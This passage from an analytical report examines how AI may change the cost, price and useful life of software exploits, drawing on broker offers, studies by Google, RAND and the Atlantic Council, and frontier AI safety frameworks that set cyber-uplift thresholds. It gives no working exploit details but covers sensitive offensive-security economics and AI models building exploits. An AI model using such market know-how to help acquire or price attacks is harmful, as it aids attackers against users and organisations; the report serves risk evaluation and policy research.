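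Laboratories could publish most of the necessary figures without revealing how an exploit works. Pesoli and colleagues recommend reporting the number of runs, the cost of failed runs, how many reports people checked and accepted, the hours they spent, and the time until the first useful finding. They also recommend reporting the work put into the software around the model. Building a system for one type of flaw can take weeks, and a laboratory that leaves this out will understate the cost of its first exploit.

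## If AI makes exploits cheaper to build, which way do prices move?

Exploits can become cheaper to build without selling for less. AI can also help software makers find and fix the flaws that exploits depend on, which lowers what an exploit is worth and can make the next one harder to build. In the earlier invented example, the phone chain cost an average of $600,000 to produce, because each attempt cost $240,000 and 40 percent of attempts succeeded. The chain was worth $4.5 million to the intelligence agency, or $250,000 a month for 18 months.

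Suppose AI cuts the production cost to $60,000, but makers also use AI to patch faster, so the chain lasts only six months. It is then worth

$250,000 × 6 = $1.5 million

to the agency, and the two sides can agree on any price from $60,000 to $1.5 million. If the chain used to sell for $3 million, the price has to fall by at least half. The shorter life alone forces this drop, because the agency would refuse to pay $3 million for six months of access even if the chain still cost $600,000 to build. But if competition had already brought the price down to $1 million, it might not change at all, even though the production cost has fallen by 90 percent.

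A lower price for the chain would not necessarily make access cheaper either. The agency paid about $167,000 a month when $3 million bought 18 months of access, but it pays $250,000 a month if $1.5 million buys only six.

Now suppose AI halves the cost of an attempt to $120,000, while hardening cuts the success rate from 40 to 10 percent. The production cost becomes

$120,000 / 0.1 = $1.2 million,

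which is twice the original. Without AI it would have been $2.4 million. AI has halved the cost of building this chain, but an outsider comparing prices before and after would probably see them rise or stay the same.

| Case | Production cost | Useful life | Most the agency would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $600,000 | 18 months | $4.5 million |
| Cheaper production, faster patching | $60,000 | 6 months | $1.5 million |
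| Cheaper attempts, hardening | $1.2 million | 18 months | $4.5 million |
| Cheaper attempts, hardening, faster patching | $1.2 million | 6 months | $1.5 million |

The last case leaves only a narrow range of prices that both sides would accept. If the chain lasted less than 4.8 months, it would be worth less to the agency than it cost to build. The team would then have no reason to build it, so there would be no price for outsiders to study.

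### What people in the industry expect

People in the security industry disagree about which of these changes will matter most, and most of them sell something that will be worth more if they are right.

In *How Leaked Exploit Chains Fueled the Age of AI-Accelerated iOS Attacks*, Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki expect supply to grow. They think that more organisations will be able to find iPhone zero-days, and that work that now takes experts a couple of months could take weeks, days or even hours. Their employer, iVerify, sells software for detecting attacks on phones, so it would benefit if such attacks became common.

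One recent exploit chain supports their view. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported in October that XBOW, a company that makes AI hacking tools, had combined three Chrome flaws into a chain that runs an attacker's code on Windows. The work took six days with a publicly available model. The $250,000 in the headline is a twelfth of the $3 million AISLE gives as the price of a Chrome exploit. Google has fixed all three flaws, so anyone who was secretly using one of them can no longer rely on it.

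In August 2026, *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) defined the new term "half-day" as a zero-day in software that AI models search so heavily that buyers have to expect the exploit to be short-lived. The software's maker does not know about the flaw, so the exploit still works, but it is already "halfway to n", or halfway to becoming an n-day. Buyers and sellers have always priced zero-days on the assumption that only the supplier and the customer know about them. With a half-day, somebody else may find the flaw even if the seller keeps every promise.

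d'Antoine also thinks AI could reduce demand, because some customers may believe they can now produce all the exploits they need. Others may find that they already own the exploit on offer, or that a rival does. The market for half-days could therefore swing quickly between glut and shortage. d'Antoine's firm, Margin Research, works in the offensive security business, so it has an interest in the article's conclusion that half-days still have value.

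In one documented case, AI has already made an exploit useless before its owner could use it. Ellis reports that Google's AI system Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, while attackers were apparently preparing to exploit it. Geenens adds in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (2026) that AI can find flaws that security teams had assumed were too old or obscure for anyone to find. Geenens works for Radware, which sells protection against attacks.

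How much this risk should lower a price depends on how often different people find the same flaw. Ellis compares two estimates from 2017. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records for two browsers, Android and OpenSSL, and found that 12.7 percent of flaws were rediscovered each year. RAND's study of privately held exploits found a rate of 5.76 percent.

An exploit chain is more exposed than a single exploit, because fixing any one of its flaws can break it. Suppose a chain uses three flaws and people rediscover each one independently. At the higher rate, the chance that somebody else finds at least one of them within 18 months is

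1 − (1 − 0.127)^(3 × 1.5) = 46 percent.

At RAND's rate, the chance of rediscovery is 23 percent. If AI doubled the higher rate from 12.7 to 25.4 percent, the chance would be 73 percent. Ellis thinks AI has already pushed the rate above 12.7 percent. That is plausible, but there is no public estimate for the flaws that governments keep secret.

AISLE expects rediscovery to affect some flaws much more than others. It argues that people who put similar questions to the same few models will find the same flaws, so those flaws will be exclusive for almost no time, while flaws that only one system can find will become more valuable. Suppose 20 other teams search the same program independently. If each has a 10 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that none finds it is 0.9^20, or 12 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, it is 82 percent. If all 20 teams instead shared a model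 and always succeeded or failed together, the chances would be 90 and 99 percent, so the gap between easy and hard flaws would be smaller. But a seller who found the flaw with that same model would have no exclusivity, because the other teams would have found it too.

AISLE sells a system that it says finds flaws other tools miss, and its own evidence is mixed. It reports that different analysis systems find mostly different flaws in the same code. If so, teams that run their models with different software may keep their finds exclusive for longer than the argument suggests. The top broker offers that AISLE cites in support also match Crowdfense's April 2024 list, which is older than the AI models that found the flaws described in the previous section.

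### Experts and the two ends of the market

Mark Dowd expects AI to help the best researchers most. Ellis paraphrases him as saying in an April 2026 interview that people who know a program well already have a good idea where to look, and can quickly dismiss the model's plausible but wrong suggestions. The notes to that interview, Security Conversations' *Mark Dowd on AI hacking, exploit chains, zero-day sales* (2026), summarise his view as being that "Mark Dowd in a box" is less of a threat than the hype suggests. Dowd directs Vigilant Labs, an offensive research company, so he would benefit if expertise stayed scarce.

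Ellis supports Dowd's view with the results of a US government contest in 2025. Seven AI systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 54 of 63 planted flaws, along with 18 real flaws that were previously unknown. Elite human teams had built the three winning systems. But the contest did not compare novices and experts using the same AI, so its results cannot show which group gains more from AI.

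*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) agrees that the most skilled hackers will probably keep an advantage for now, but expects AI to turn rare expertise into something ordinary criminals can buy. The Anthropic engineers who got working exploits overnight without security training are evidence for this view. Both sides could be right if novices catch up on poorly defended software while experts pull further ahead on phones.

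Ellis, who founded the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, concludes that the market is splitting. A few governments pay millions for full exploit chains, while many smaller agencies buy cheap tools that work at the press of a button. Cellebrite, which sells such tools, increased its revenue 23 percent to $401 million in 2024. According to Ellis, Dowd attributes the split to exploitation getting harder, which forces a company to choose between a few rich customers and many poorer ones. A split alone would therefore not be evidence of AI's effect on the market.

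An average price would hide this kind of split. Suppose a broker buys eight simple exploits for $50,000 each and two phone chains for $3 million each, for an average of $640,000. A few years later it buys 38 simple exploits for $20,000 each and two chains for $4 million each. The average falls by two-thirds to $219,000, although a chain costs a third more.

Ellis also explains how chains could become more expensive even as flaws become cheaper to find. A modern chain needs five or more components, where three were enough five years ago. If every component took the same amount of work, AI would have to cut the cost of each by 40 percent to keep a five-component chain from costing more than the old three-component one.

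### Cheaper repairs and other routes

Software makers can use AI too. According to Ellis, Dowd expects them to rebuild large parts of their software, as well as the systems that deliver patches, much faster than the two years such projects used to take. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects code to become harder to exploit than ever, but only after a risky transition in which attackers have the same tools. deSouza runs security products at Google Cloud, which sells protection for that transition.

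Google was already making Android more secure before the latest AI models were released. It reduced memory-safety flaws in Android from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, partly by writing new code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. AI could speed up this kind of work, but a rise in Android exploit prices would not by itself show that it had.

Faster repair also only helps if users get the patch. Ellis notes that owners patch only 54 percent of flaws in edge devices such as firewalls, and that the median fix takes 32 days. If AI helps Apple and Google more than it helps firewall makers, phone exploits could become more expensive while firewall exploits become even cheaper.

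Buyers who find phone exploit chains too expensive can look for the same information elsewhere. They might take messages from a cloud backup or location data from a phone company. Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon broke into nine US telecommunications companies and stole the call records of more than a million subscribers, without needing to hack the subscribers' phones.

If the agency in the example could get the same information from a cloud account for $50,000 a month, a chain that lasted six months would be worth at most $300,000 to it. A seller whose production cost had risen to $1.2 million could not sell to the agency without taking a loss. Prices for phone chains could therefore fall, or disappear, because phones had become too hard to hack.

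### How would an AI effect look different?

Price, the number of exploits sold and their useful life can together rule out some of these explanations, though price alone cannot separate them. Prices tend to fall both when exploits become cheaper to build and when buyers lose interest, but sales tend to rise in the first case and fall in the second.

| What changes | Price per exploit | Exploits sold | Useful life |
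|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes exploits cheaper to build | Falls if sellers compete | Rises, with more new flaws | No immediate change |
| Makers or rivals find flaws sooner | Falls, but a month of access may cost more | May rise as buyers replace broken exploits | Falls |
| Hardening makes exploits harder to build | Rises | Falls | Little change |
| Buyers want more exploits | Rises | Rises | Falls if heavier use exposes them |
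| Buyers switch to other routes | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| Leaked exploits spread | Falls for the leaked exploits and close substitutes | Falls, although attacks increase | Falls as attacks expose them |

The clearest sign of cheaper production would be that prices fell for exploits of the same specification while sales rose and exploits stayed usable for as long as before. But an influx of researchers would produce the same pattern, and may have done so during the iPhone glut of 2020. To tell the two causes apart, observers would also need to know whether each researcher was producing more exploits and whether prices fell soon after a capable model came out.

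Comparing targets would also help isolate AI's effect. Suppose that in the year after a new model appears, the price of exploits that gain higher privileges on Windows falls from $100,000 to $40,000, while the price of exploits for a product the model handles badly falls from $100,000 to $80,000. If the same general causes cut both prices by a fifth, AI could account for the Windows price's further fall from $80,000 to $40,000. The comparison works less well if researchers respond to the model by moving from one product to the other, because that changes both prices.

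The price of an exploit for the latest phone may not change if AI makes the exploit cheaper to build while new protections make it more expensive. AI should still lower the price of exploits for an older model without those protections, as long as as many people use that model as before and its patches arrive no faster.

Contract terms may reveal a shorter useful life before prices do. In the earlier instalment example, the seller of a $1 million chain received half after testing and two later payments of $250,000 if no patch had appeared, and could expect $927,500 in total. If faster patching raised the chance of a patch from 10 to 30 percent a month, the same contract would bring in

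$500,000 + 0.7 × $250,000 + 0.7² × $250,000 = $797,500.

The seller would have to raise the contract price by 16 percent, to $1.16 million, to expect as much as before. The whole increase would be due to the exploit becoming less durable. Shorter payment periods or more promises of free replacements would also be useful evidence that exploits had become less durable.

### Offers and rewards in 2025 and 2026

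The best-documented broker offers are too early to show how the newest models have affected prices. Crowdfense's iPhone offer had not changed by April 2026, but Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only that month. The $20 million smartphone offer was made even earlier, in August 2025.

In November 2026, the researcher Bruce Dang explained on a podcast why his security firm, Calif, refuses to sell what the notes by Security Conversations call a "$50 million iPhone exploit chain". The figure is seven times Crowdfense's top offer for an iPhone chain, but it is not a sale price, and the notes don't tie it to a buyer's offer. Dang also said checking results is now the real bottleneck, which would fit a market where flaws are plentiful and reliable exploits are still scarce.

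Apple's rewards have moved in both directions. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki report that Apple cut its reward for completely bypassing a Mac's privacy controls from $50,000 to $5,000. In October 2025 it had announced that it would quadruple its reward for a one-click iPhone exploit chain. This pattern could arise if low-value bugs became easier to find while the most valuable targets became harder to attack, but Apple also said it was paying less for kinds of attack that rarely occur in practice. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki warn that a flood of AI-assisted reports could lower more rewards.

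Some new exploits are released for free, so they never have a price. In July 2026, Poireault interviewed a researcher who had published more than 30 demonstration exploits without first telling the makers of the affected products (*Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits*). A free exploit can lower the price of similar ones on sale, but anyone who tracks only sales will miss the free release.

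### More disclosed flaws, more attacks on patched ones

The best evidence on volume is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). According to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026), the number of newly disclosed flaws more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The number that attackers exploited grew more slowly, and most of that growth was in n-days. The n-day row below is the difference between the other two rows.

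| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 | 38% |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 | 180% |
| Total | 10.5 | 18 | 71% |

N-days account for 60 percent of the increase. The rise in zero-days depends heavily on August, when attackers exploited 22. The average for the other seven months was about 9.4, not much above the 2025 level. Google concluded that rapid use of high-risk exploits, "rather than a flood of new zero-days", drove the increase (quoted in Greig 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*).

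Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and turn them into exploits. That would be consistent with the low cost of the exploits Mythos Preview built for known flaws in Linux and Windows. When N-days are cheap and quick to exploit, attackers have less reason to buy zero-days, at least for products whose owners patch slowly. Cheap N-day exploits should have less effect on the price of a phone exploit chain, since phones usually update much sooner.

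AI used for defence can also help attackers. Hacktron's AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust, a program for connecting to computers remotely. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the public announcement, and five more groups were doing so within a week. The discovery ended the flaw's value as a secret but gave attackers a useful n-day, a flaw that is already publicly known.

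Google also reported that 50 percent of the flaws it identified as probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Researchers tend to point their AI agents at important software, so this difference does not mean that AI is better at finding serious flaws. Google believes public records undercount AI discoveries.

Counts of exploited flaws are a poor substitute for sales figures. Google Threat Intelligence Group defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public, and says it may not know of every case. If a government buys a phone exploit chain and uses it carefully enough to avoid detection, those flaws will not appear in the count. Better detection would also raise the count, even if sales stayed the same.

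Evidence that attackers themselves build zero-day exploits with AI is still limited. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google announced the first case in which it believes an attacker did so. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented that by finding it first. An exploit built with AI and found before its first use is cheaper to produce but has a shorter useful life.

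The time between disclosure and attack was shrinking before the latest AI models. According to Ellis, it had fallen from 32 days to five by 2024. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) reports a mean of minus seven days, meaning that attackers start exploiting a flaw on average a week before a patch exists. These figures don't measure how long an exploit lasts after someone buys it.

### The criminal market

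Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, describes a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of exploits advertised on criminal sites between January and October 2026. BI.ZONE found that Microsoft products accounted for 32 percent of the advertisements, WordPress for 15 percent (mostly because of flaws in plug-ins), and Fortinet and Linux for 7 percent each. Exploits for running code remotely made up 34 percent, and those for gaining higher privileges made up 27 percent.

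Some sellers offered several flaws at once, including a bundle of five in a single WordPress plug-in. Cheap AI searches could produce bundles like this, but so could one person who had studied a badly written plug-in. Counting the bundles offered in earlier years would show whether they had become more common.

Some deals closed in less than six hours, while Shwartz described a 14-day testing period for sales to governments. The criminal buyers may have tested less, trusted the seller or worried that the exploit would soon stop working. A fast sale could also mean the price was too low. In a quarter of the advertisements, sellers claimed that the exploit worked on current versions, but the study gives no independent confirmation of their claims.

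### Coruna and DarkSword

Supply can grow without anyone building a new exploit. Coruna and DarkSword, two kits of ready-to-use iPhone exploits, became public knowledge in March 2026. According to Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, governments and criminals used them in mass attacks through websites that infected visitors' phones. They describe Coruna as a resold kit, which one criminal group used to steal cryptocurrency.

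Three Buddy Problem, a security podcast, has discussed a likely connection between Coruna and the case of Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's code to Operation Zero. If that is right, criminals obtained part of an expensive research programme for much less than it cost to develop. A fall in the price of iPhone attacks after such a leak would not indicate how much it costs to build a new exploit chain.

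Both kits later leaked in full. Until then, many of the flaws they used had no public exploit, even years after being patched. Attackers could now copy working code to target phones whose owners had not updated, and Apple released patches for older iPhones vulnerable to Coruna. Growth from copying should show up in the data as more attacks using the same flaws, whereas cheaper production should bring more new flaws into use.

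The leaks could also make AI more useful for building new chains. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki argue that AI had made iPhone flaws easier to find but not to exploit, because the necessary techniques were trade secrets. The leaked kits contain some of those techniques, and AI models can learn from them. If a model later uses one to build a new iPhone chain, both the model and the leak will have helped lower the production cost.

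## Can the market tell AI evaluators what secret and open sources cannot?

AI companies test new models for hacking ability and use the results to decide which safeguards a release needs. Some of their danger thresholds have depended on how much a model reduces the cost of an attack, so their evaluators need to know what attacks cost without AI.

Google DeepMind (2025) set such a threshold in version 2.0 of its safety framework. A model reached it if its help cut the overall cost of high-impact cyberattacks by "an order of magnitude or more". An attack that used to take $1 million in labour and expenses would have to cost $100,000 or less. A second threshold covered models that could drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations, but it had no numerical cutoff.

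Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer includes the tenfold figure. A model now reaches the cyber threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on how many attacks take place, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A tenfold saving may add little harm if it goes to a state that would have attacked anyway. Halving the cost could add a lot if 50 criminal groups can then afford an attack. Evaluators therefore still need to know what attacks cost, and also who can afford them.

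Other companies face the same problem. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes an emerging consensus among the group's members on core cyber thresholds. The Forum also advises companies to look for bottlenecks in attacks where a model's help would make a real difference.

### An inflation index for attacks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the most detailed public method. It proposes tracking attack costs much as economists track inflation through the price of a fixed basket of goods. Evaluators would follow the cost of a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks divided into phases. They would test how much a model reduces the time and skill each phase takes, then combine the results into a "cost differential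 score".

To find the most expensive phases, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. Two experts made the estimates for seven of the attacks. For each of the other six, one expert made the estimates and a second reviewed them. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the working time into dollars at $500,000 a year, and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of an attack's resources.

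| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Building the tools ("weaponization") | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivering them | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Breaking in | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Installing malware | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Controlling it remotely | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Reaching the final goal, such as stealing data | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

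The last figure falls to $16,500 without SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign that reached its victims through a software update.

These shares show why a fall in exploit prices could not have settled whether a model had reached the tenfold threshold. If a phase takes a share s of an attack's resources and AI makes that phase k times cheaper, the whole attack becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times cheaper. Building the tools takes 35.9 percent on average. If AI made that phase ten times cheaper and changed nothing else, the attack would become only about 1.5 times cheaper. Even if the three largest phases became free, the saving would be less than fourfold. The result would be closer to tenfold for an operation that consists almost entirely of building an exploit, such as hacking one person's phone.

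Neither the current framework nor the 2025 evaluation method uses broker prices. Rodriguez and colleagues cite RAND's study of 200 exploits to show that finding a zero-day can take months, but their dollar figures come from the experts' estimates and an assumed salary of $500,000 a year. That salary works out to about $1,900 per working day, while RAND's study used $805, so the same exploit would cost 2.4 times as much to build under Google's assumption. Sale prices could provide a rough outside check, because they reflect what developers around the world will accept rather than what Google pays.

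Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 hacking challenges, and it solved 11. They reported its success rates and a chart of potential savings by phase, but did not calculate a dollar saving for the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash is long out of date, but the method could still work with newer models.

### What can an attacker afford?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) starts from the attacker's budget instead of the attack's cost. Model weights are the numbers that store what an AI model has learned, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sort possible thieves into five levels. The top level is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public research, working for years on one target with a budget of up to $1 billion. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by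 a co-author's company, the levels range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and the report estimates which levels could carry out each of 38 kinds of attack.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later applied the five attacker levels to the theft of research know-how, drawing on expert consultations and published literature. Google DeepMind also uses RAND's scale for its own security and recommends a level slightly above the second for models that reach its cyber threshold.

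Exploit prices could help translate these budgets into abilities. The top level's definition gives a sum of money but does not list what it would buy. At Crowdfense's top offer of $7 million, an iPhone chain would use less than 1 percent of a $1 billion budget, but an attacker with $1 million could not buy one.

When evaluators estimate how much AI helps an attacker, an exploit's price can matter more than its production cost, because the attacker can buy the exploit instead of building it. Suppose an exploit costs $200,000 to build without AI and $60,000 with it, while a firm with several customers sells licences for $100,000. Building the exploit with AI saves 40 percent for a government that can buy a licence and 70 percent for a criminal group that no firm will sell to. An evaluator who knew only the two production costs would overestimate how much AI helps the government.

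### Secret contracts and government money

The market can be a third source of knowledge only if sellers know things that are not classified and do not just reflect government demand. Outsiders must also be able to get that knowledge, and it must concern attacks that matter.

Secrecy is the most obvious problem. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an Atlantic Council study, compares how the United States and China acquire exploits. The US government classifies many of its exploit contracts, and companies often need security clearances to bid for them. Many employees of the large contractors used to work for the military or intelligence agencies. People who know an exploit's final price may therefore break the law by revealing it.

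However, much of the work happens outside this system. Foreigners generally cannot get US clearances, but DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said that foreign researchers and small firms supply classified contracts through layers of middlemen. A researcher in Europe who spends a year on a phone exploit knows how long it took, which attempts failed and what the first buyer paid, without having seen a classified document. So details of the work are more likely to be unclassified than details of the final sale.

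Government demand distorts prices more than it distorts other kinds of market knowledge. People at the Atlantic Council's later roundtables told Roberts and colleagues that buyers concentrate on a few targets, such as iPhones and Android phones. Brokers follow the buyers and show little interest in smaller flaws, even when someone could combine those flaws to reach the same goal. An exploit may therefore be cheap because governments do not want it, rather than because it is easy to build.

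Rival governments compete for the same exploits, so no single agency controls every price. More importantly, evaluators do not have to rely on prices. If a firm took six months to build an exploit last year and takes two months to build one to the same specification this year, the work has become faster, whatever the buyer paid. Firms' records of hours and failed attempts are therefore more useful to evaluators than their sales figures.

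### Sellers who do not know what buyers want

Even people in the trade see only part of the market. Sellers told DeSombre Bernsen that some agencies will not say which product they want to hack, so a firm may work on an exploit that its customer never intended to buy. Other agencies have bought a firm's whole catalogue to hide which exploit they wanted, though this is probably becoming less common as exploits get more expensive. Some agencies object when a supplier sells to another agency, and a few suppliers avoid selling even unrelated products elsewhere for fear of upsetting a customer.

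Individual prices are almost meaningless when a buyer purchases a whole catalogue. A subscription of the kind sold in the early 2010s, at $2.5 million for 25 zero-days, works out at $100,000 each. But an agency that wanted only one of the 25 was willing to pay $2.5 million for it. The seller may not know which figure better reflects what an exploit was worth to the buyer.

Outsiders can still learn a good deal from interviews. DeSombre Bernsen spoke to about 30 people, and her sources estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide consistently produce zero-day exploits. A few well-chosen interviews could therefore cover a significant part of the trade. But in such a small group, the exact price and target of a recent sale could be enough to identify the seller, so interviewees are much more likely to give price ranges than details of individual sales.

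### Passwords, phishing and old flaws

The market also reveals little about the most common ways of breaking in. DeSombre Bernsen stresses that zero-days are not the dominant method, and that phishing or an n-day often works just as well. *Picking AI's Brain*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of RAND's report, lists patched flaws and stolen credentials alongside zero-days as ways to steal a model's weights. AI could make all of these attacks easier and cause severe harm without affecting the price of a phone exploit chain.

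Evaluators can study many of these attacks without the market. They can give a model a public patch and see whether it builds an exploit, or test its phishing messages on volunteers. They have a much harder time learning what it takes to build a chain that works reliably on millions of well-protected phones, which is what exploit developers know best. Building the tools was also the most common bottleneck in the Google experts' estimates, in nine of the 13 attacks. But that phase includes writing malware as well as exploits, so the estimates do not show how much of the cost the exploit market could explain.

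The market therefore covers a narrow set of attacks, so high prices for phone exploit chains are not evidence that hospitals are safe from ransomware. But evaluators would otherwise struggle to measure the attacks it does cover.

### What each group can know

The table compares what people in each position are able to know. They publish much less.

| | Government agencies | Open researchers | Exploit developers and brokers |
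|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Time spent by their own teams, but often not by their suppliers | Time and model costs in their own experiments | Time spent by their own staff; a broker may know only what it paid |
| Failed attempts | Their own | Their own, and those in benchmarks that count every attempt | Their own abandoned projects |
| Reliability | Tests and results from real operations | Tests on a limited number of devices | Tests against a customer's specification, with little news from operations |
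| Demand | Their own needs | Very little | Orders and enquiries, although buyers may hide what they want |

Agencies have the best evidence on reliability because they see what happens when an exploit fails on a real target. But an agency that buys through several middlemen may not know who built the exploit, let alone how long that took. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure that an exploit they have bought is unique.

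Open researchers have the best published evidence on failed attempts, since some benchmarks report the cost of every run. They know least about demand, and their exploits rarely have to meet a customer's standard of reliability. Some government customers have a third party test an exploit, which adds time and cost. Testing may also reveal the seller's methods to a competitor, and the product's maker may patch the flaw before the tests are finished.

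Of the three groups, only developers routinely build exploits to customers' standards and can include people without security clearances. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said an exploit for a widely used product now takes 6 to 18 months or more to develop, compared with days or weeks in the early 2000s. At the daily labour cost in RAND's study, 6 to 18 months of one developer's time would cost about $105,000 to $315,000, which is 3.5 to 10.5 times RAND's estimate of $29,900 per exploit.

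The two estimates are for different products. RAND's covers a mix of exploits from 2002 to 2016, while the interviewees were describing heavily protected products that may need a whole chain of exploits. It is also unclear whether the 6 to 18 months include projects that failed. Even so, no price list could have provided this information. The interviews ended in March 2025, before the AI models that found the flaws described earlier, so the range is also a rough baseline for measuring how much those models have helped.

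### What the interviews found

The Atlantic Council's two studies are the best recent examples of what confidential interviews can achieve. DeSombre Bernsen spoke to company founders, security researchers and current and former officials between December 2024 and March 2025. Many asked for anonymity, and she often cites a second interviewee to support the first.

She also disclosed that many of her sources were current or former colleagues, and that one was her husband, who manages a US military research programme on automating exploit chains. Her study recommends expanding that programme. She says her findings are probably only part of the wider truth.

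Roberts and colleagues held two online roundtables in November and December 2025, along with individual interviews. Their sources included people who arrange exploit sales. Participants can correct one another in a roundtable, but they may be less open about prices in front of competitors. The second study is not fully independent of the first, because DeSombre Bernsen helped shape its early focus.

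The studies differ widely on how much middlemen add to the price. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who does not know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that it could cost the final customer $750,000 to $1 million. The people who spoke to Roberts and colleagues described a markup of 10 to 15 percent for each broker. At those rates, it would take 15 to 22 brokers in a row to turn $100,000 into $750,000.

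Chains that long are hard to believe, so something else probably explains most of the difference. Some middlemen may resell exploits for whatever the customer will pay, and others may improve them or combine them into chains. The official may also have been describing an unusually bad deal for the researcher. Evaluators should not use either figure to estimate a developer's cost from a government's price.

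Future interviews could be more useful if researchers asked the same firms the same questions every year. Suppose five firms privately report their work on one type of exploit to a trusted organisation, which publishes only the totals:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 40 | 40 |
| Working exploits | 12 | 20 |
| Labour, at $25,000 a month | 480 months, $12 million | 400 months, $10 million |
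| AI models | $0 | $1 million |
| Cost per working exploit | $1 million | $550,000 |

The production cost, which includes failed projects that sale prices do not show, fell by 45 percent. AI may not have caused the whole reduction, because the firms may also have hired better people or the software may have become easier to attack. Asking the firms which projects used AI would help isolate its effect, although they might use it first on their easiest projects. The randomised trial described earlier would be more convincing but much more expensive.

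Neither Atlantic Council study proposes such a survey. Firms would need a reason to take part, such as seeing how their own costs compare with the average. Some would need their customers' permission, and the firms with the most classified work might have to leave that work out.

### Evidence from courts

Courts can obtain documents that no firm would give an interviewer, as the Williams and WhatsApp cases showed. But they collect evidence to decide a case, not to measure costs, and may seal the details evaluators need. Once the software maker has patched the flaw, judges could help by disclosing the type of product and how long it took to develop.

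More lawsuits could also make the trade more secretive. DeSombre Bernsen found that exploit sellers and officials were worried about the WhatsApp case because the argument relied on explaining how NSO's exploits worked. The US hacking law exempts national security work, but courts have not yet tested whether that exemption would protect American exploit firms from a similar lawsuit. A firm that fears being sued has a good reason not to keep detailed records, or not to share them.

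### Reports from brokers

Roberts and colleagues want brokers and resellers that bid for government contracts to disclose their suppliers, investors and parent companies. They also propose better company registries and a certification programme for brokers that follow good practice. These measures would help governments avoid abusive or sanctioned suppliers, but none would require brokers to report prices, hours or failed attempts.

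DeSombre Bernsen proposes that the US government sponsor its own broker, based at a federally funded research centre. The broker would buy exploits directly from researchers, including foreigners, and pass them to the agencies that need them. The aim is to cut out expensive middlemen and make payments more predictable. The broker would also learn which offers researchers accepted or refused and how well the exploits performed in tests. It would have more of the information evaluators need than any other organisation outside the agencies.

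The broker could use these records to publish a price index, though that goes beyond what DeSombre Bernsen suggests. The index would have to combine many sales, because a price based on one or two could reveal what an agency had bought. It might also have to appear months late, a serious limitation for measuring AI, since Xint's cost of finding the same Chrome flaw fell tenfold between July and September 2026. A large new buyer would also affect the prices it was trying to measure. If the government classified the index, only evaluators with clearances could use it, as with other secret sources.

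### Public rewards

A public reward produces evidence that anyone can check. A software maker could offer a fixed sum for an exploit that meets a precise specification, pay for every new flaw, and publish how many people claimed the reward. AI companies could help fund the reward if winners had to report how many hours they worked, how many attempts failed and whether they used AI. Bounty programmes already provide some evidence of difficulty, but they seldom publish details of the work involved.

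The results would still be incomplete. People who fail have no reason to report their hours, so the organisers might have to pay some participants to keep records whether or not they succeed. Brokers can also offer more than the reward for the best phone exploit chains. A reward would probably work better for browsers or older phones, where the gap between bounties and broker prices is smaller.

China's disclosure law creates another difficulty, because since 2021 it has required companies operating there to report flaws to the government within 48 hours. When an Alibaba engineer reported a critical flaw in Log4j, a widely used program, to its maintainers before telling the government, regulators suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months. If researchers at a Chinese company claimed a reward, the Chinese government could therefore learn of the flaw before it was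 patched. But excluding Chinese researchers would shut out a group that found 27 percent of the flaws reported to the bounty programmes of Apple, Android and Microsoft from 2017 to 2023.

### The risks of buying exploits for research

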